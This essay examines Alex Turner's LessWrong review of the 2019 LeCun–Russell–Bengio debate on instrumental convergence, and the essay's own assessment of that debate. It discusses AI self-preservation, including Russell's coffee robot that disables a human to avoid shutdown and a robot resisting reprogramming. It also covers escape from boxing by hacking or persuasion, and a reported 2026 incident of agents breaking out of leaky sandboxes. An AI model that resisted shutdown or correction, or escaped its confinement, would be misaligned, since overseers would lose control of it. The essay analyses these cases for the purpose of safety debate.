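# Alex Turner's review of the 2019 LeCun–Russell–Bengio debate on instrumental convergence

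## Who wrote the review, and what it was for

In September 2019, several well-known AI researchers argued on Facebook about whether AI systems would try to stay switched on and gain power even if nobody built them to want either. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, started the thread by sharing "Don't Fear the Terminator", a short opinion piece he and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published in *Scientific American*. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, objected to it. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, asked LeCun questions and tried to summarize everyone's positions. Francesca Rossi, Richard Mallah and a few others also commented. Ben Pace, who works on the discussion site LessWrong, reposted the comments there and on its sister site for researchers, the Alignment Forum, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence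 between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019). Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with many different final goals would pursue the same means, such as survival and resources.

In January 2021 Alex Turner, a graduate student working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence, reviewed the debate transcript for LessWrong's yearly selection of its best posts. He concluded that the debate was historically important but too confused and informal to include.

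### The author and the date

Turner writes on LessWrong as TurnTrout. His profile there lists his full name, his current job as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, and his personal website, where he has republished the review. When Filan (2021) interviewed him for a podcast in September of that year, he was at Oregon State University, advised by Prasad Tadepalli, and was studying AI agents by looking at the range of goals they can achieve.

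LessWrong's archive dates the review to 12 January 2021, at 03:57 UTC, and lists its reading time as two minutes. Turner also posted the text as a comment under the transcript. The review is short because he put most of his detailed criticism in a separate Google document, where he annotated the debate, mostly checking whether individual claims held up. That document seems to be lost, which leaves only the review and a few comments for anyone checking his verdict. Turner wrote in September 2024 that he had probably hosted it from his university account, which he lost access to in 2022.

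Turner had a stake in the subject. He had spent the summer of 2019 trying to prove that instrumental convergence exists, and he was still looking for the right definitions when the debate began on 26 September. He recalls in the review that he wanted to give the debaters a paper formalising their question but did not yet have one. A first account of his results, written with Logan Smith, appeared on LessWrong that December, which made it eligible for the same selection as the transcript. Turner completely rewrote it for the selection, as he explains in *2019 Review Rewrite*, and posted his own favourable review of it. He was therefore marking down an informal debate for its lack of theory while his own theory was up for the same vote. LessWrong's rules allowed this and Turner was open about it, but it is relevant to how much weight his verdict deserves.

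### How the 2019 Review worked

LessWrong is a community blog about human rationality, and a large share of its posts concern AI. Starting with the posts of 2018, its organisers have run a yearly review to decide which old posts still hold up. They announced the second round on 1 December 2020 in *The LessWrong 2019 Review*. They wanted to improve incentives for writing on the site, produce a "Best of 2019" collection and a printed book, and make known what the community thought of the year's most important posts. They waited a year so that the excitement around new posts would fade before anyone judged them.

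The process had three stages:

- From 1 to 14 December, anyone who had registered before 2019 could nominate any post written in 2019.
- From 14 December to 11 January, any user could review a post that had at least two nominations.
- From 11 to 25 January, users who had registered before 2019 could vote on every post that had at least one review.

Each voter had 500 points to spread over the posts, under a quadratic system in which each further vote for the same post takes more points than the last. This lets people show how strongly they feel while discouraging them from putting all their points into one post. The organisers planned two tallies, one for all voters and one for users with more than 1,000 karma (the site's running score of upvotes), and expected to give the high-karma tally about 70 per cent of the weight. They also offered $2,000 for the top posts and another $2,000 for the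 best reviews and nominations.

Turner published his review on the evening of 11 January, California time, the final day for reviews. The post opening the vote followed less than a day later.

The transcript had reached this stage because people nominated it. Rob Bensinger thought it might help two groups of readers: people who already knew AI alignment and wanted to see why the field was not converging on safety, and newcomers who wanted leading researchers' views for guidance. He doubted that it stood well on its own, and suggested printing it with some of the comments or an analysis by Pace. Another supporter had found it valuable for understanding experts who do not worry about alignment, and thanked Pace for rescuing it from Facebook, "a terrible format for a public debate".

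The organisers asked reviewers to discuss how a post had been useful, how it connected to the wider intellectual landscape, whether it was sound, how its author could improve it, and what further work should follow. These questions suit an essay better than a transcript, because the organisers also hoped that authors would answer their critics and revise. Pace could fix typos and formatting, and offered to make changes for anyone he had quoted, but he could not repair LeCun's or Russell's reasoning. The one practical question left for Turner was whether the transcript belonged among the best writing of the year, which is separate from whether the debate was worth having. Turner said he was glad that it had happened.

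A post needed a review to reach the ballot, and a hostile review counted as much as a friendly one, so a reviewer could help a post qualify by arguing against it. According to the results in *2019 Review*, 88 people voted on 116 posts. The vote led to the book *The Engines of Cognition*, a four-volume set of more than 50 essays that LessWrong launched in December 2021. It includes the essay by Turner and Smith.

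### Adam Shimi's separate project

Adam Shimi, another alignment researcher, was also writing reviews in those months, but he did not write the one of the debate. His list of reviews for the 2019 Review has five entries. They cover a sequence of posts he calls a classic of the alignment literature, the difference between selection and control as kinds of optimisation, the possibility that an AI system could interfere with its own training, ways of building causal models from published papers, and advice for people setting up research groups.

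Shimi's larger effort began after the voting had closed. On 9 January 2021 he had argued for founding a journal of AI alignment, and on 16 February, in *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, he announced a more modest project. He, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret would review a range of Alignment Forum posts in depth and ask authors and readers whether the reviews were useful. They hoped to use the answers to develop guidelines for an official review process. Shimi admitted that he did not know how to write a good review of a technical post. Like many people, he tended to comment on work close to his own or to use someone else's paper to discuss his own ideas. Members of the LessWrong team supported the project, but it was unofficial.

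In *Reviews for the Alignment Forum*, Shimi, Collman and Perret say they wanted to get a better idea of what peer review for AI alignment would look like. They asked readers to suggest posts but excluded anything that was clearly not a research output, such as podcast transcripts and pointers to surveys. They would almost certainly have excluded a transcript of a Facebook argument too.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about when advanced AI might arrive, offered several of his own posts. Asked to choose one, he picked "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute", in which he imagines what researchers could build with a trillion times more computing power (an OOM is an order of magnitude, a factor of ten). The three reviewers wrote that the post's relevance seemed to rest mostly on the hypothesis that this much computing power could plausibly become available soon. In the comments on *Review of "Fun with +12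 OOMs of Compute"*, Kokotajlo thanked them but objected that he neither assumed nor believed this.

Kokotajlo started from an existing forecast that gave a 50 per cent chance that twelve more orders of magnitude of compute would be enough for transformative AI, given the ideas available in 2020. If his scenarios persuade a reader to raise that figure to 80 per cent, the reader must assign the extra 30 points to increases below twelve orders of magnitude. Spreading them in the same proportions as the old forecast puts some of them on increases that developers could reach within years. By his calculation, the median date for transformative AI then falls in the late 2030s, without anyone ever obtaining the full trillionfold increase.

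One of the reviewers conceded misreading Kokotajlo, who had written that most of the probability should lie "by" a certain level of computing power, not "at" it. The reviewer still wanted to know why scenarios designed for twelve orders of magnitude should change anyone's mind about six, arguing that knowing how to make something for a trillion dollars is no evidence that it can be made for a million. Kokotajlo answered that ruling out the highest estimates ought to raise all the others. As came out later in the thread, this is right only if the new evidence bears equally on all the remaining estimates, and they did not settle whether it did. Kokotajlo was right about what his post assumed, and the reviewers' remaining question was fair, but it took his replies to separate the two points.

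### The basic concepts

The idea of instrumental convergence is older than the debate. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, credits it to work by Steve Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, states it as the thesis that a wide range of ends have common means, such as self-preservation, preserving one's desires, self-improvement and acquiring resources. Thorstad's version says that a wide variety of agents will find power useful for their goals, and *hence* will pursue it. Somebody could accept that power is useful and still doubt that a particular machine would pursue it.

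The word "convergence" refers to many goals leading to one strategy. The wiki article *Instrumental convergence* illustrates this with an enormous alien machine strung with superconducting cables. Someone who found it could tell that advanced engineers had built it, but not what it was for, because such cables are useful for many purposes. Turner thought "robust instrumentality" was a better name, but he mostly used "instrumental convergence" in the review so that readers could follow.

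A mathematical version of the thesis needs a model of an agent making choices, usually a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available to the agent in each state, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for what happens. The rule that assigns the rewards is the agent's objective, also called its reward function. Value alignment, a phrase that comes up often in the debate, means making an AI system's objective match what people want. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and the optimal policy is the one with the highest expected reward.

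Russell supplied a household example in the thread. A robot gets a reward only for fetching coffee. A human in the house might switch it off along the way, and the robot has a button that disables the human. Let the reward for delivering the coffee be 1, and let *p* be the chance that the human switches the robot off first. If the robot simply goes for the coffee, its expected reward is

(1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0 = 1 − *p*.

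If the robot presses the button first, and the button always works and pressing it doesn't reduce the reward, the expected reward is 1. With *p* at one in a hundred, the expected reward without pressing is 0.99, so the optimal policy includes pressing the button. The same holds for any *p* above zero, and the calculation doesn't assume that the robot wants to survive. If pressing the button reduced the reward by *c*, the robot would gain from pressing it only when *p* was larger than *c*.

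If the robot were rewarded for fetching tea or the morning paper instead of coffee, the calculation would come out the same. This is a simple example of instrumental convergence. Pressing the button is also a small case of power-seeking in Turner's sense, which means acting to keep or gain the ability to achieve many different goals, because a robot that has been switched off can't fetch anything. But some objectives give the opposite result. For example, a robot rewarded only for being switched off would not press the button.

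## What the debaters argued

The thread began with *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a Scientific American article in which Zador and LeCun argue that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They define intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which leaves the goal open. They argue that animals want to survive because natural selection favoured the ones that did. AI systems never went through natural selection, so they have no survival instinct unless somebody gives them one. Among Asian elephants, females live in close groups with no clear hierarchy, while the equally intelligent males fight each other for mates. To Zador and LeCun, this suggests that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence.

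Both thought AI could do harm. They expected people to use it as a weapon, and they cited a prediction that it could eventually displace 47 per cent of American jobs. In their worst case, superintelligent robots fight World War III because humans order them to.

The first commenter, Elliot Olds, replied that the people who worry about AI seeking power don't assume any such instinct. They think power and survival help with almost any goal. For example, an AI system told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist shutdown because it would interfere with making money. Olds added that LeCun had often written about AI risk without ever answering this argument.

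### Russell's coffee robot

Russell expressed the point mathematically with the coffee robot described above, which does best by disabling the human. He stressed that the robot doesn't need hatred or a love of power to do this.

Zador and LeCun had considered two possible sources of a survival drive, evolution and deliberate design. Russell's example adds a third, planning. A system that works out how to reach a goal will protect itself whenever the goal depends on its survival. Zador and LeCun's evolutionary argument doesn't rule this out, since they themselves say that intelligence can serve whatever goals people set.

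LeCun quoted a *Vanity Fair* article in which Russell had said that "any goal whatsoever" gives a machine a reason to preserve its own existence. That claim is too strong, because a robot rewarded only for being switched off would have no such reason. In the thread, Russell claimed only that the robot in his example would press the button, which is correct.

Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why people would make machines that were not aligned with their values. Russell answered that they do it all the time. In what he calls the standard model of AI, designers assume that they know the objective, fix it, and build a machine to optimise it. His first example was social media companies, which had maximised clicks. His second was Google, which had trained a photo-labelling system to minimise its total number of errors, as if all errors were equally bad. The system labelled a picture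 of the software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend, who are both Black, as gorillas. His third, taken from the inventor Danny Hillis, was the fossil-fuel company that maximises profit.

LeCun replied that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell thought this proved his case. The platform was not especially intelligent, but it was very powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and its designers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun found the story unremarkable because bad side effects had appeared and the company had taken measures against them.

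Facebook's ranking software suggests that LeCun and Russell both had a point. Facebook employs capable engineers, so the case counts against LeCun's view that only very stupid people would give a powerful machine a bad objective. It also supports his view that people can change a bad objective once they see the damage. But the software had no means of stopping its engineers from changing it, and Russell was worried about machines that could.

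Russell used the fossil-fuel example to answer a different claim, LeCun's statement that existential threats to humanity "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell asked whether anybody had designed climate change. He said that people created corporations to pursue a fixed objective, and that the oil companies had foreseen global warming five decades earlier and run a campaign that outwitted everybody else. "They didn't win the academic argument but they won in the real world," he wrote. This is a good counterexample to LeCun's claim if climate change is an existential threat, a view Russell attributed to "many" people without arguing for it. It is weaker as evidence about machines, because people ran the companies and could have chosen differently.

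Russell wanted machines to be uncertain about what people want. Such machines would leave alone any part of the world whose value to people was unclear. He did not think researchers could solve the problem by working out the right objective in advance and installing it. He also advised against using reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) with a fixed objective in systems that deal with people, because those systems would learn to manipulate them.

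### LeCun's brakes

LeCun said he understood instrumental convergence but thought it would matter only in a fantasy world where people clever enough to build superintelligent machines would foolishly give them "moronic objectives with no safeguards". He compared Russell's argument to a warning that cars without brakes will kill people, which is true, but carmakers fit brakes.

In the coffee example, the penalty *c* for pressing the button acts as a brake. With *c* at 0.05 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown, the robot leaves the human alone. Russell and LeCun are each right about the robot they describe, but they disagree about which robot people will build.

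The brake is harder to design than the analogy makes it seem. If the coffee is worth 10 instead of 1, a 1 per cent chance of shutdown lowers the robot's expected reward by 0.1. That is more than the penalty of 0.05, so the robot again chooses to press the button. The designers have to set the penalty high enough for every task the robot might take on and attach it to every way of avoiding shutdown, because penalizing the button doesn't stop the robot from locking the door.

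LeCun listed five safeguards. A LessWrong reader replied that each one matches an existing research problem that is much harder than it looks. The reader didn't explain the difficulties, but other people in the discussion raised some of them, and the coffee example shows others.

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself and people can turn it off. Researchers study this under the name of task-limited AI. However, Russell's robot presses the button on the way to the coffee, before this safeguard applies, and many jobs that people would give to a capable machine, such as running a business, have no natural end.
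2. Designers will put safeguard terms into the objective. This matches research on limiting an AI system's side effects and getting it to follow norms. Richard Mallah objected in the thread that there are too many caveats to add each one explicitly, and that companies have strong incentives to sell AI before they have made it safe enough.
3. Designers will be able to add new terms when a machine behaves badly in a way nobody foresaw. Researchers call a system that accepts such corrections corrigible. The trouble is that a machine maximising its present objective has a reason to avoid corrections. If somebody reprograms the coffee robot to fetch tea, it will fail to deliver the coffee just as surely as if somebody had switched it off.
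4. Physics limits even a superintelligent machine, and people could attack it. LeCun noted that a virus has far less intelligence than a person and can still kill one. The matching research is on "boxing", which means confining an AI system so that it can affect the world only through channels its operators control. Another reader answered that an intelligent enough system could hack its way out or persuade somebody to help it.
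5. People could build a second machine solely to neutralise the first. LeCun expected it to win every time if it had similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones. This resembles research on using some AI systems to keep others safe, but the designers now have to get the guard's objective right too.

LeCun meant these as successive lines of defence, so finding a weakness in each does not show that all would fail together. If each of the five failed independently one time in ten, all five would fail together once in 100,000 times. But the failures might well be linked. A machine that could plan around the penalty might also hide its behaviour from the people who would correct it, and the same mistake about what people want could end up in both the machine and its guard.

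### Would a capable machine understand the request?

*Fetch The Coffee!*, a LessWrong post written in October 2019 in response to the debate, defends LeCun's claim that a superintelligent machine with a stupid objective is a fantasy, and does so better than LeCun did. A simple coffee robot, a kind of Roomba with a cup holder, can't do much harm because its programmers have fixed nearly everything it does. The worry is about a general machine that can carry out requests nobody trained it for. To fetch coffee, it has to work out whose coffee to bring and how much, whether freezing it to avoid spills would be acceptable, and whether a picture of a cup would do. If it can answer these questions as a person would, it seems odd that it would go wrong on whether it may kill someone on the way. Perhaps, then, it is hard to build general intelligence without getting some safeguards as a by-product.

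The main objection in the comments is that understanding a request differs from caring about it. The general machine's real objective would be something like "satisfy requests", and fetching coffee would be one step towards it. Such a machine could fetch the coffee perfectly and also breed a new race of beings whose requests were easier to satisfy. The objection holds if designers have to write the underlying objective by hand and get it slightly wrong. It is weaker if the machine learns what to aim for the same way it learns what words mean. Neither side could show which of these would be true of a general machine, but the post does make it harder to treat Russell's toy robot as a model of a superintelligent one.

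### Laws, and the lack of autonomous machines

LeCun thought humanity had been correcting bad objectives for thousands of years. Parents teach children how to behave. Laws punish theft, so people who want to avoid punishment acquire "don't steal" as an instrumental goal. Governments also use laws to control corporations, which LeCun counted as superhuman entities. He thought machines should be easier to correct than people, because engineers can change a machine's objective directly. He also expected autonomous systems to have a trainable part in their objective, so that their handlers could teach them good behaviour without reprogramming them.

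He admitted that the control of corporations and governments "occasionally fails" and called this a more immediate existential threat than AI. The admission weakens the analogy, because a superintelligent machine would have more in common with a powerful corporation than with a child. Laws also work because the people who break them are usually weaker than the state.

Bengio agreed that engineers have much more control over machines than over people, but worried that future systems might be clever enough to foil attempts to give them safe objectives. LeCun answered that people could then build equally powerful systems to set the objectives. He compared this to a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network, the generator, produces outputs such as images and a second, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real ones. Bengio, who helped invent these networks, replied that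 discriminators tend to be biased. If the discriminator stops learning while the generator keeps optimising against it, the generator produces a single kind of output that scores well. An AI judge with fixed flaws would therefore be a poor source of objectives for a powerful system, because optimisation would push the system to find those flaws.

LeCun also argued that the dangerous machines did not exist. He said that engineers trained AI systems in advance to optimise an objective, and that the systems then carried out their task "with no regards to the objective", so they could not spontaneously depart from what they had learned. Machines that came up with new strategies existed only in games and simple simulations. He wrote that the debaters were "arguing about the sex of angels" because nobody yet had even the beginnings of a design for an autonomous machine.

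Russell called this a very weak argument. His warning applied to anything that optimises a fixed objective, so people can see that a future system will cause trouble without knowing how it will achieve its objective more effectively. LeCun's description was fair for most AI products in 2019, but it justifies putting off the question only if safeguards will be quick to develop once the machines arrive. He supported that only with the history of other technologies, noting that early jetliners lost their wings and early cars had no seat belts.

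### Zador's unlikely solution

Zador questioned whether disabling the human was optimal. He argued that a robot that isn't omnipotent would take a serious risk by killing people, because they might retaliate or might already have built well-armed robots to protect themselves. An omnipotent robot would have countless other ways to survive, such as putting an impenetrable force field around its off switch. He concluded that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy.

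Russell replied that this was like denying that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. He said pressing the button was optimal in the problem he had specified. Zador responded that someone asked for two numbers that add up to 4 could answer 642 and −638, which is correct but not a natural or likely answer. He thought people focused on killing because it is a human habit.

Zador's point about retaliation also fits into the coffee example. Let *q* be the chance that other people stop the robot after it disables the human. Pressing the button then yields 1 − *q* and not pressing yields 1 − *p*, so the robot presses only if retaliation is less likely than shutdown. In a world with police, that could rule out many attacks, but it would not rule out quieter, less risky ways of staying on, such as Zador's own force field. Russell pointed out that a robot nobody can ever switch off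 is one of the things he and his colleagues are trying to prevent.

### Bengio's summary

Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle imperfect alignment between a machine's objective and their own values. He was not sure they could, but thought it reasonable to hope so. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of fixing the problem, while Russell was unwilling to take the remaining risk with humanity's existence, though neither side had given such a number. A literal 0.1 per cent chance of killing nearly eight billion people amounts to almost eight million expected deaths, so someone could share LeCun's optimism and still want much more research.

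Bengio had a separate worry that didn't depend on superintelligence. He argued that even if safeguards exist, one person might leave them out through stupidity or, more likely, greed for power. He also argued that companies and governments can have interests that conflict with the common good, and that AI could concentrate more power in their hands. He wanted to prevent any person, company or AI system from having too much power.

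He raised the same concern in reply to LeCun's plan to correct objectives as problems appear. When the agents were individual people, mistakes were limited and local. More intelligent agents can exploit gaps in the rules more easily, and more powerful ones do greater damage by exploiting them, which leaves society less time to notice and react. This is probably the best reply to LeCun in the thread, because it accepts his examples of successful correction and explains why they might not apply to more capable agents.

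### What they agreed on, and where they stand now

Near the end, LeCun listed points he and Russell might agree on. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, and people must update them whenever bad effects emerge. There should also be an easy way to train minor aspects of an objective through simple interaction, much as parents teach children. LeCun thought they might disagree about the risk of inadvertently building systems powerful enough to threaten humanity's existence, with bad objectives that were "(somehow) un-modifiable." Russell's coffee robot example explains how this could happen, since the robot itself has a reason to prevent people from modifying its objective.

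LeCun and Bengio met again in 2023 at a public Munk Debate in Toronto on whether AI research and development poses an existential threat. Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark said that it does. LeCun, arguing alongside the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, made much the same argument as in 2019, that people would solve the problem.

LeCun has not changed his mind. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he was not worried about incidents such as the one that July in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. He said that the agents had done "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes meant to confine them were leaky. Russell's coffee robot would also be doing what it was asked to do. Park Ji-eun (2026), of the Korean news site iNews24, quoted LeCun later that month as saying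 that developing AI under proper safety standards is safer than building jet aircraft.

Bengio's position has shifted the most. He changed course after ChatGPT came out, and in 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build AI that is safe by design. In September 2026 he made the instrumental-goals argument himself in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, and a month later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he wrote that motivated reasoning had long led him to play down his colleagues' warnings. Russell told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* in January 2026 that nobody should build AI that matches humans in every respect until its makers can show that it is safe. After the Hugging Face incident, Gardels quoted Russell in *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* as describing a point at which AI systems achieve their objectives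 "even if they're not aligned with what we want".

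## What the review concluded, and whether its reasons hold

Turner thought the debate was historically important but did not belong in the 2019 Review. He called it "really, really confused". He didn't think people had significantly changed their minds or that the debate was particularly illuminating, and he thought it lacked the philosophical insight he expected from one of the year's best essays. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio, and he granted that LeCun and Zador sometimes made good points. But he objected that they were all arguing informally, without agreed definitions, about something he believed mathematics could make precise. He wrote that he would never introduce anyone to the subject through this debate.

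Rob Bensinger's nomination had said the transcript could help both newcomers and people who already knew AI alignment. Turner agreed that it could help the second group, because it recorded what certain famous researchers thought in 2019, but he thought newcomers might find it disorienting. He quoted Bensinger's suggestion of printing the transcript with comments or an analysis, but didn't respond to it.

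Nobody seems to have checked how newcomers fared. One LessWrong reader, who later mentioned the debate while discussing a paper by LeCun, found it long and hard to skim and admitted not finishing it. Turner's claim about changed minds is better supported, at least for the debaters. Bengio said he liked Russell's idea of making machines uncertain about what people want, and LeCun ended by listing points of agreement, but neither gave up a position he had held at the start.

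The Google document with Turner's line-by-line comments is lost, so his verdict rests on the few arguments in the review itself. The comments might have shown which other claims he thought were wrong.

### Evolution and the survival instinct

The subtitle of LeCun and Zador's article says that AI never needed to evolve, "so it didn't develop the survival instinct" that leads to an impulse to dominate. Turner wrote that this seemed to affirm the consequent, because even if evolution produces a survival instinct, something that never evolved could still have one.

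Turner is right that the inference is invalid, but he calls it affirming the consequent when it is actually denying the antecedent. Denying the antecedent means accepting "if A, then B", learning that A is false, and concluding that B is false too. For example, evolution gave birds the ability to fly, but it would be a mistake to conclude that aeroplanes can't fly because they didn't evolve. Affirming the consequent would mean seeing an aeroplane fly and concluding that it had evolved. Both mistakes treat "if A, then B" as though it also meant "if B, then A", so the wrong name doesn't weaken Turner's criticism.

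The criticism is more damaging to the line under the article's headline than to the article itself, which also considers deliberate design as a source of a survival drive. The article's conclusion would follow if the sources it considers were the only ones. Its real fault is that it overlooks planning as another source, as Russell had shown with the coffee robot more than a year before Turner's review.

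Turner credited the article with one good question: if people choose an AI system's objective, why must that objective reward seeking power? The coffee robot example is only a partial answer, because it shows that one objective rewards disabling a human in one situation, but not how many other objectives would do the same.

### The orangutans

LeCun compared safeguards to brakes, then added that instrumental subgoals are "much weaker drives of behavior than hardwired objectives". He asked how else anyone could explain why non-social animals such as orangutans don't try to dominate. Turner cited this as an example of how people reason when they lack a theory. He ended the review with a pun, saying the debate "monkeys around too much" to be included.

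A reader who thought LeCun's point was insightful asked Turner what was wrong with it. Turner replied that LeCun had claimed too much. He accepted that orangutans are some evidence against power-seeking being common, because their kind of mind doesn't seem to prioritize power. But this doesn't show that instrumental subgoals are weak. Orangutans might behave differently if they were much more capable, or their kind of mind might be hard to reproduce in a machine.

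Turner also had trouble working out what LeCun meant. On one reading, the claim is true by definition, because an instrumental subgoal only ever serves some other objective. He assumed LeCun was asking the more useful question of whether we learn more about an AI system's behaviour from its particular objective than from what most objectives have in common.

LeCun may also have meant that simple terms in the objective would outweigh any subgoal the machine came up with. This reading fits the context, because he had just said that designers could use such terms to prevent bad behaviour. But the claim isn't true by definition. Whether it holds depends on the numbers, as with the penalty in the coffee example, and studying orangutans won't show a designer whether a machine's penalty is large enough.

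Orangutans are also an odd example. They live mostly alone, so they have few others to dominate and may gain little by trying. An orangutan could therefore leave its neighbours alone even if it vigorously pursued every useful subgoal. The elephants in LeCun and Zador's article are a better example, because males and females are equally intelligent but only the males fight for dominance.

Turner then wrote a stronger version of LeCun's argument. In this version, some animals, such as humans, seem to have a drive for power, and others, such as orangutans, do not. It is therefore possible to design agents of some intelligence that don't seek power, and designers will try to. Why expect their machines to turn out more like humans than like orangutans? Turner noted that even this version assumes a single scale running from orangutans to humans, and asked where a personal computer would go on it.

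This version is worth taking seriously because it concerns what designers will aim for and whether they will succeed, which is what LeCun and Russell were arguing about. But orangutans are far less intelligent than the machines that worried Russell, so showing that a mind can be both fairly intelligent and uninterested in power is weak evidence about whether designers can keep that combination as they make machines more capable. Another commenter questioned the example itself, saying that competition between male orangutans can turn violent and occasionally ends in death, which suggested to the commenter that power-seeking is hard to eliminate.

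Turner still thought LeCun was overselling the evidence, but he conceded that on reflection he "wouldn't pick out the point for such strong ridicule". The concession matters because the orangutan remark was the only passage from the thread that Turner quoted in the review as an example of bad reasoning. He is fairer to LeCun in his reply in the comments than in the review, and he explains the problem better there.

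### Whether anyone saw that the question was about probability

Turner mainly objected that "no one realizes" what they should be debating. He wanted the debaters to settle on a model of the world, say what kinds of objective an AI system might have, and then ask how likely seeking power is to be the best way to achieve such an objective. Someone more worried about training could instead ask how likely a system is to learn to seek power.

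Zador came close to asking this. He argued that killing all humans would almost never be the best strategy for a robot, and that the scenarios in which it would be were "probably close to a set of measure 0". An event of measure zero has a probability of zero even if it is conceivable, such as getting exactly one half when picking a number at random between 0 and 1. Zador was therefore making a very strong claim about probability. His remark about 642 and −638, which add up to 4 but are an unlikely answer, made the same point. He was saying that dangerous solutions are rare, which could be true even though Russell had proved that one exists in one model.

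However, Zador estimated the probability of the wrong thing. Suppose a robot has a thousand equally good ways to stop people from switching it off, one of which is killing everyone, and it picks one at random. It is certain to stop people from switching it off, even though the chance that it kills everyone is only one in a thousand. Zador's own alternative, a force field around the off switch, would be among the other 999 ways. The debaters would probably have noticed this if they had first agreed on what counts as seeking power. Zador also didn't say which scenarios he was counting or how much weight each should get, so "measure 0" has no definite meaning. Turner's complaint is a good one on both points.

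LeCun's closing statement is harder to reconcile with it. In *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, he suggests that he and Russell may disagree about "the risk of inadvertently producing systems" that have bad objectives, that nobody can modify, and that are powerful enough to threaten humanity. This would be a disagreement about the probability that all three conditions hold, which is a more complete description than Turner's.

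Suppose, for illustration, that there is a one in ten chance that a very powerful machine has a bad objective. If people would fail to correct such a machine one time in ten, as an optimist might think, the overall risk is one in a hundred. If the machine has a reason to resist correction and usually succeeds, so people fail nine times in ten, the risk is nine in a hundred. Turner wanted the debaters to discuss something close to how often bad objectives give a machine that reason. LeCun had named the overall risk, and Turner's question concerns the part of it on which LeCun and Russell differed most.

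Bengio also treated the disagreement as one about probability when he guessed that LeCun and Zador would be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem. But nobody specified the possible worlds and objectives, or gave a figure of his own. A LessWrong reader similarly complained that LeCun had called it unlikely that AI would destroy the world without saying how unlikely. If LeCun meant a 20 per cent chance, the reader wrote, then "even in his opinion we have a problem".

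Another reader thought that LeCun and Russell disagreed about whether a theory is needed in advance. In this reader's view, LeCun tinkers, fixes problems as they come up, and looks for a theory afterwards, while Russell wants a theory first so that the worst problems never arise. Someone replied by mentioning LeCun's earlier argument with the researcher Ali Rahimi, in which LeCun blamed an attitude like Rahimi's for making the field abandon neural networks for more than ten years despite ample evidence that they worked. The person replying feared that LeCun was right about how to make AI more capable and would wrongly assume that the same approach works for safety.

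This weakens Turner's criticism that the debate lacked "formal grounding", at least as a criticism of LeCun, who may not have wanted any. Turner also told a reader that he didn't plan to circulate his arguments to LeCun and the others until his own paper had passed peer review.

### What readers got from the debate

The best case for the transcript came from readers who treated it as evidence about the debaters. The supporter who thanked Pace for rescuing it from Facebook concluded, roughly, that the unworried experts expect alignment to be easy, and control of AI systems to be easy enough that any gaps won't matter. This reader also changed their mind somewhat, coming to think that most of the danger lies in subtle failures of alignment, because people would notice the obvious ones.

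A moderator curated the transcript, meaning that LessWrong promoted it to readers. The moderator said it seemed like a real conversation, and thought it particularly valuable for LessWrong to engage with outside perspectives. Pace defended calling it an "actual debate". He admitted that it was only a bare-bones one, but said he had never seen these people really have this conversation before, and argued that the first sample gives the most information.

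Other readers were less enthusiastic. One saw a lot of people talking past each other and thought the debate was good for an internet argument but disappointing for experts on a serious topic. Another wanted to make the debaters read *Metaphors We Live By*, a book about how metaphors shape thought, and suggested that anyone who argued like this might not be smart enough to build anything dangerous. LessWrong moved this comment off the Alignment Forum. The person who explained the decision thought the comment had a valid objection behind it, but hoped that everyone relevant to AI alignment could get value from discussing their work on the forum and thought sniping would make that harder.

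Turner's complaint that the debate was not illuminating applies better to the thread than to the discussion under the transcript. One commenter there noticed that each side treated the other's work as easy. AI researchers say "just add safeguards", while safety researchers talk as though someone could just build a superintelligence. The commenter argued that since nearly everyone thinks their own job is hard, safety researchers saying so is little evidence of whether there is a crisis. Someone replied that the belief could come before the job, because people who think safety is trivial don't choose to work on it.

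In another exchange, a reader suggested that developers would learn to build safeguards because they must stop an immature AI system from destroying itself. The answer was that such safeguards protect the machine, and a robot can learn not to jump off high places without learning to avoid damaging things people care about. This is a useful reply to LeCun's confidence that engineers will work out safety along the way, and nobody in the thread made it. Exchanges like these support Bensinger's suggestion to publish the transcript with some of the comments.

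People also kept using the transcript. Its LessWrong page lists more than 30 later posts and comments that link to it, the last from January 2023. Turner and Smith linked to it in their post on power-seeking. Other links come from a request for the names of reasonable people who are confident that AI won't kill everyone, and from a post asking why AI researchers think doom is so unlikely. These last two titles suggest that some people used the debate for the purpose Turner accepted, to find out what researchers who don't worry about AI think, though a link doesn't show that someone admired the debate.

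### The vote

LessWrong published the results on 1 February 2021. The main table ranks posts by the votes of users with at least 1,000 karma. The debate, which Turner had criticised, came last at number 115. His own competing post on power-seeking, written with Smith, tied for 18th place (listed as 18.5).

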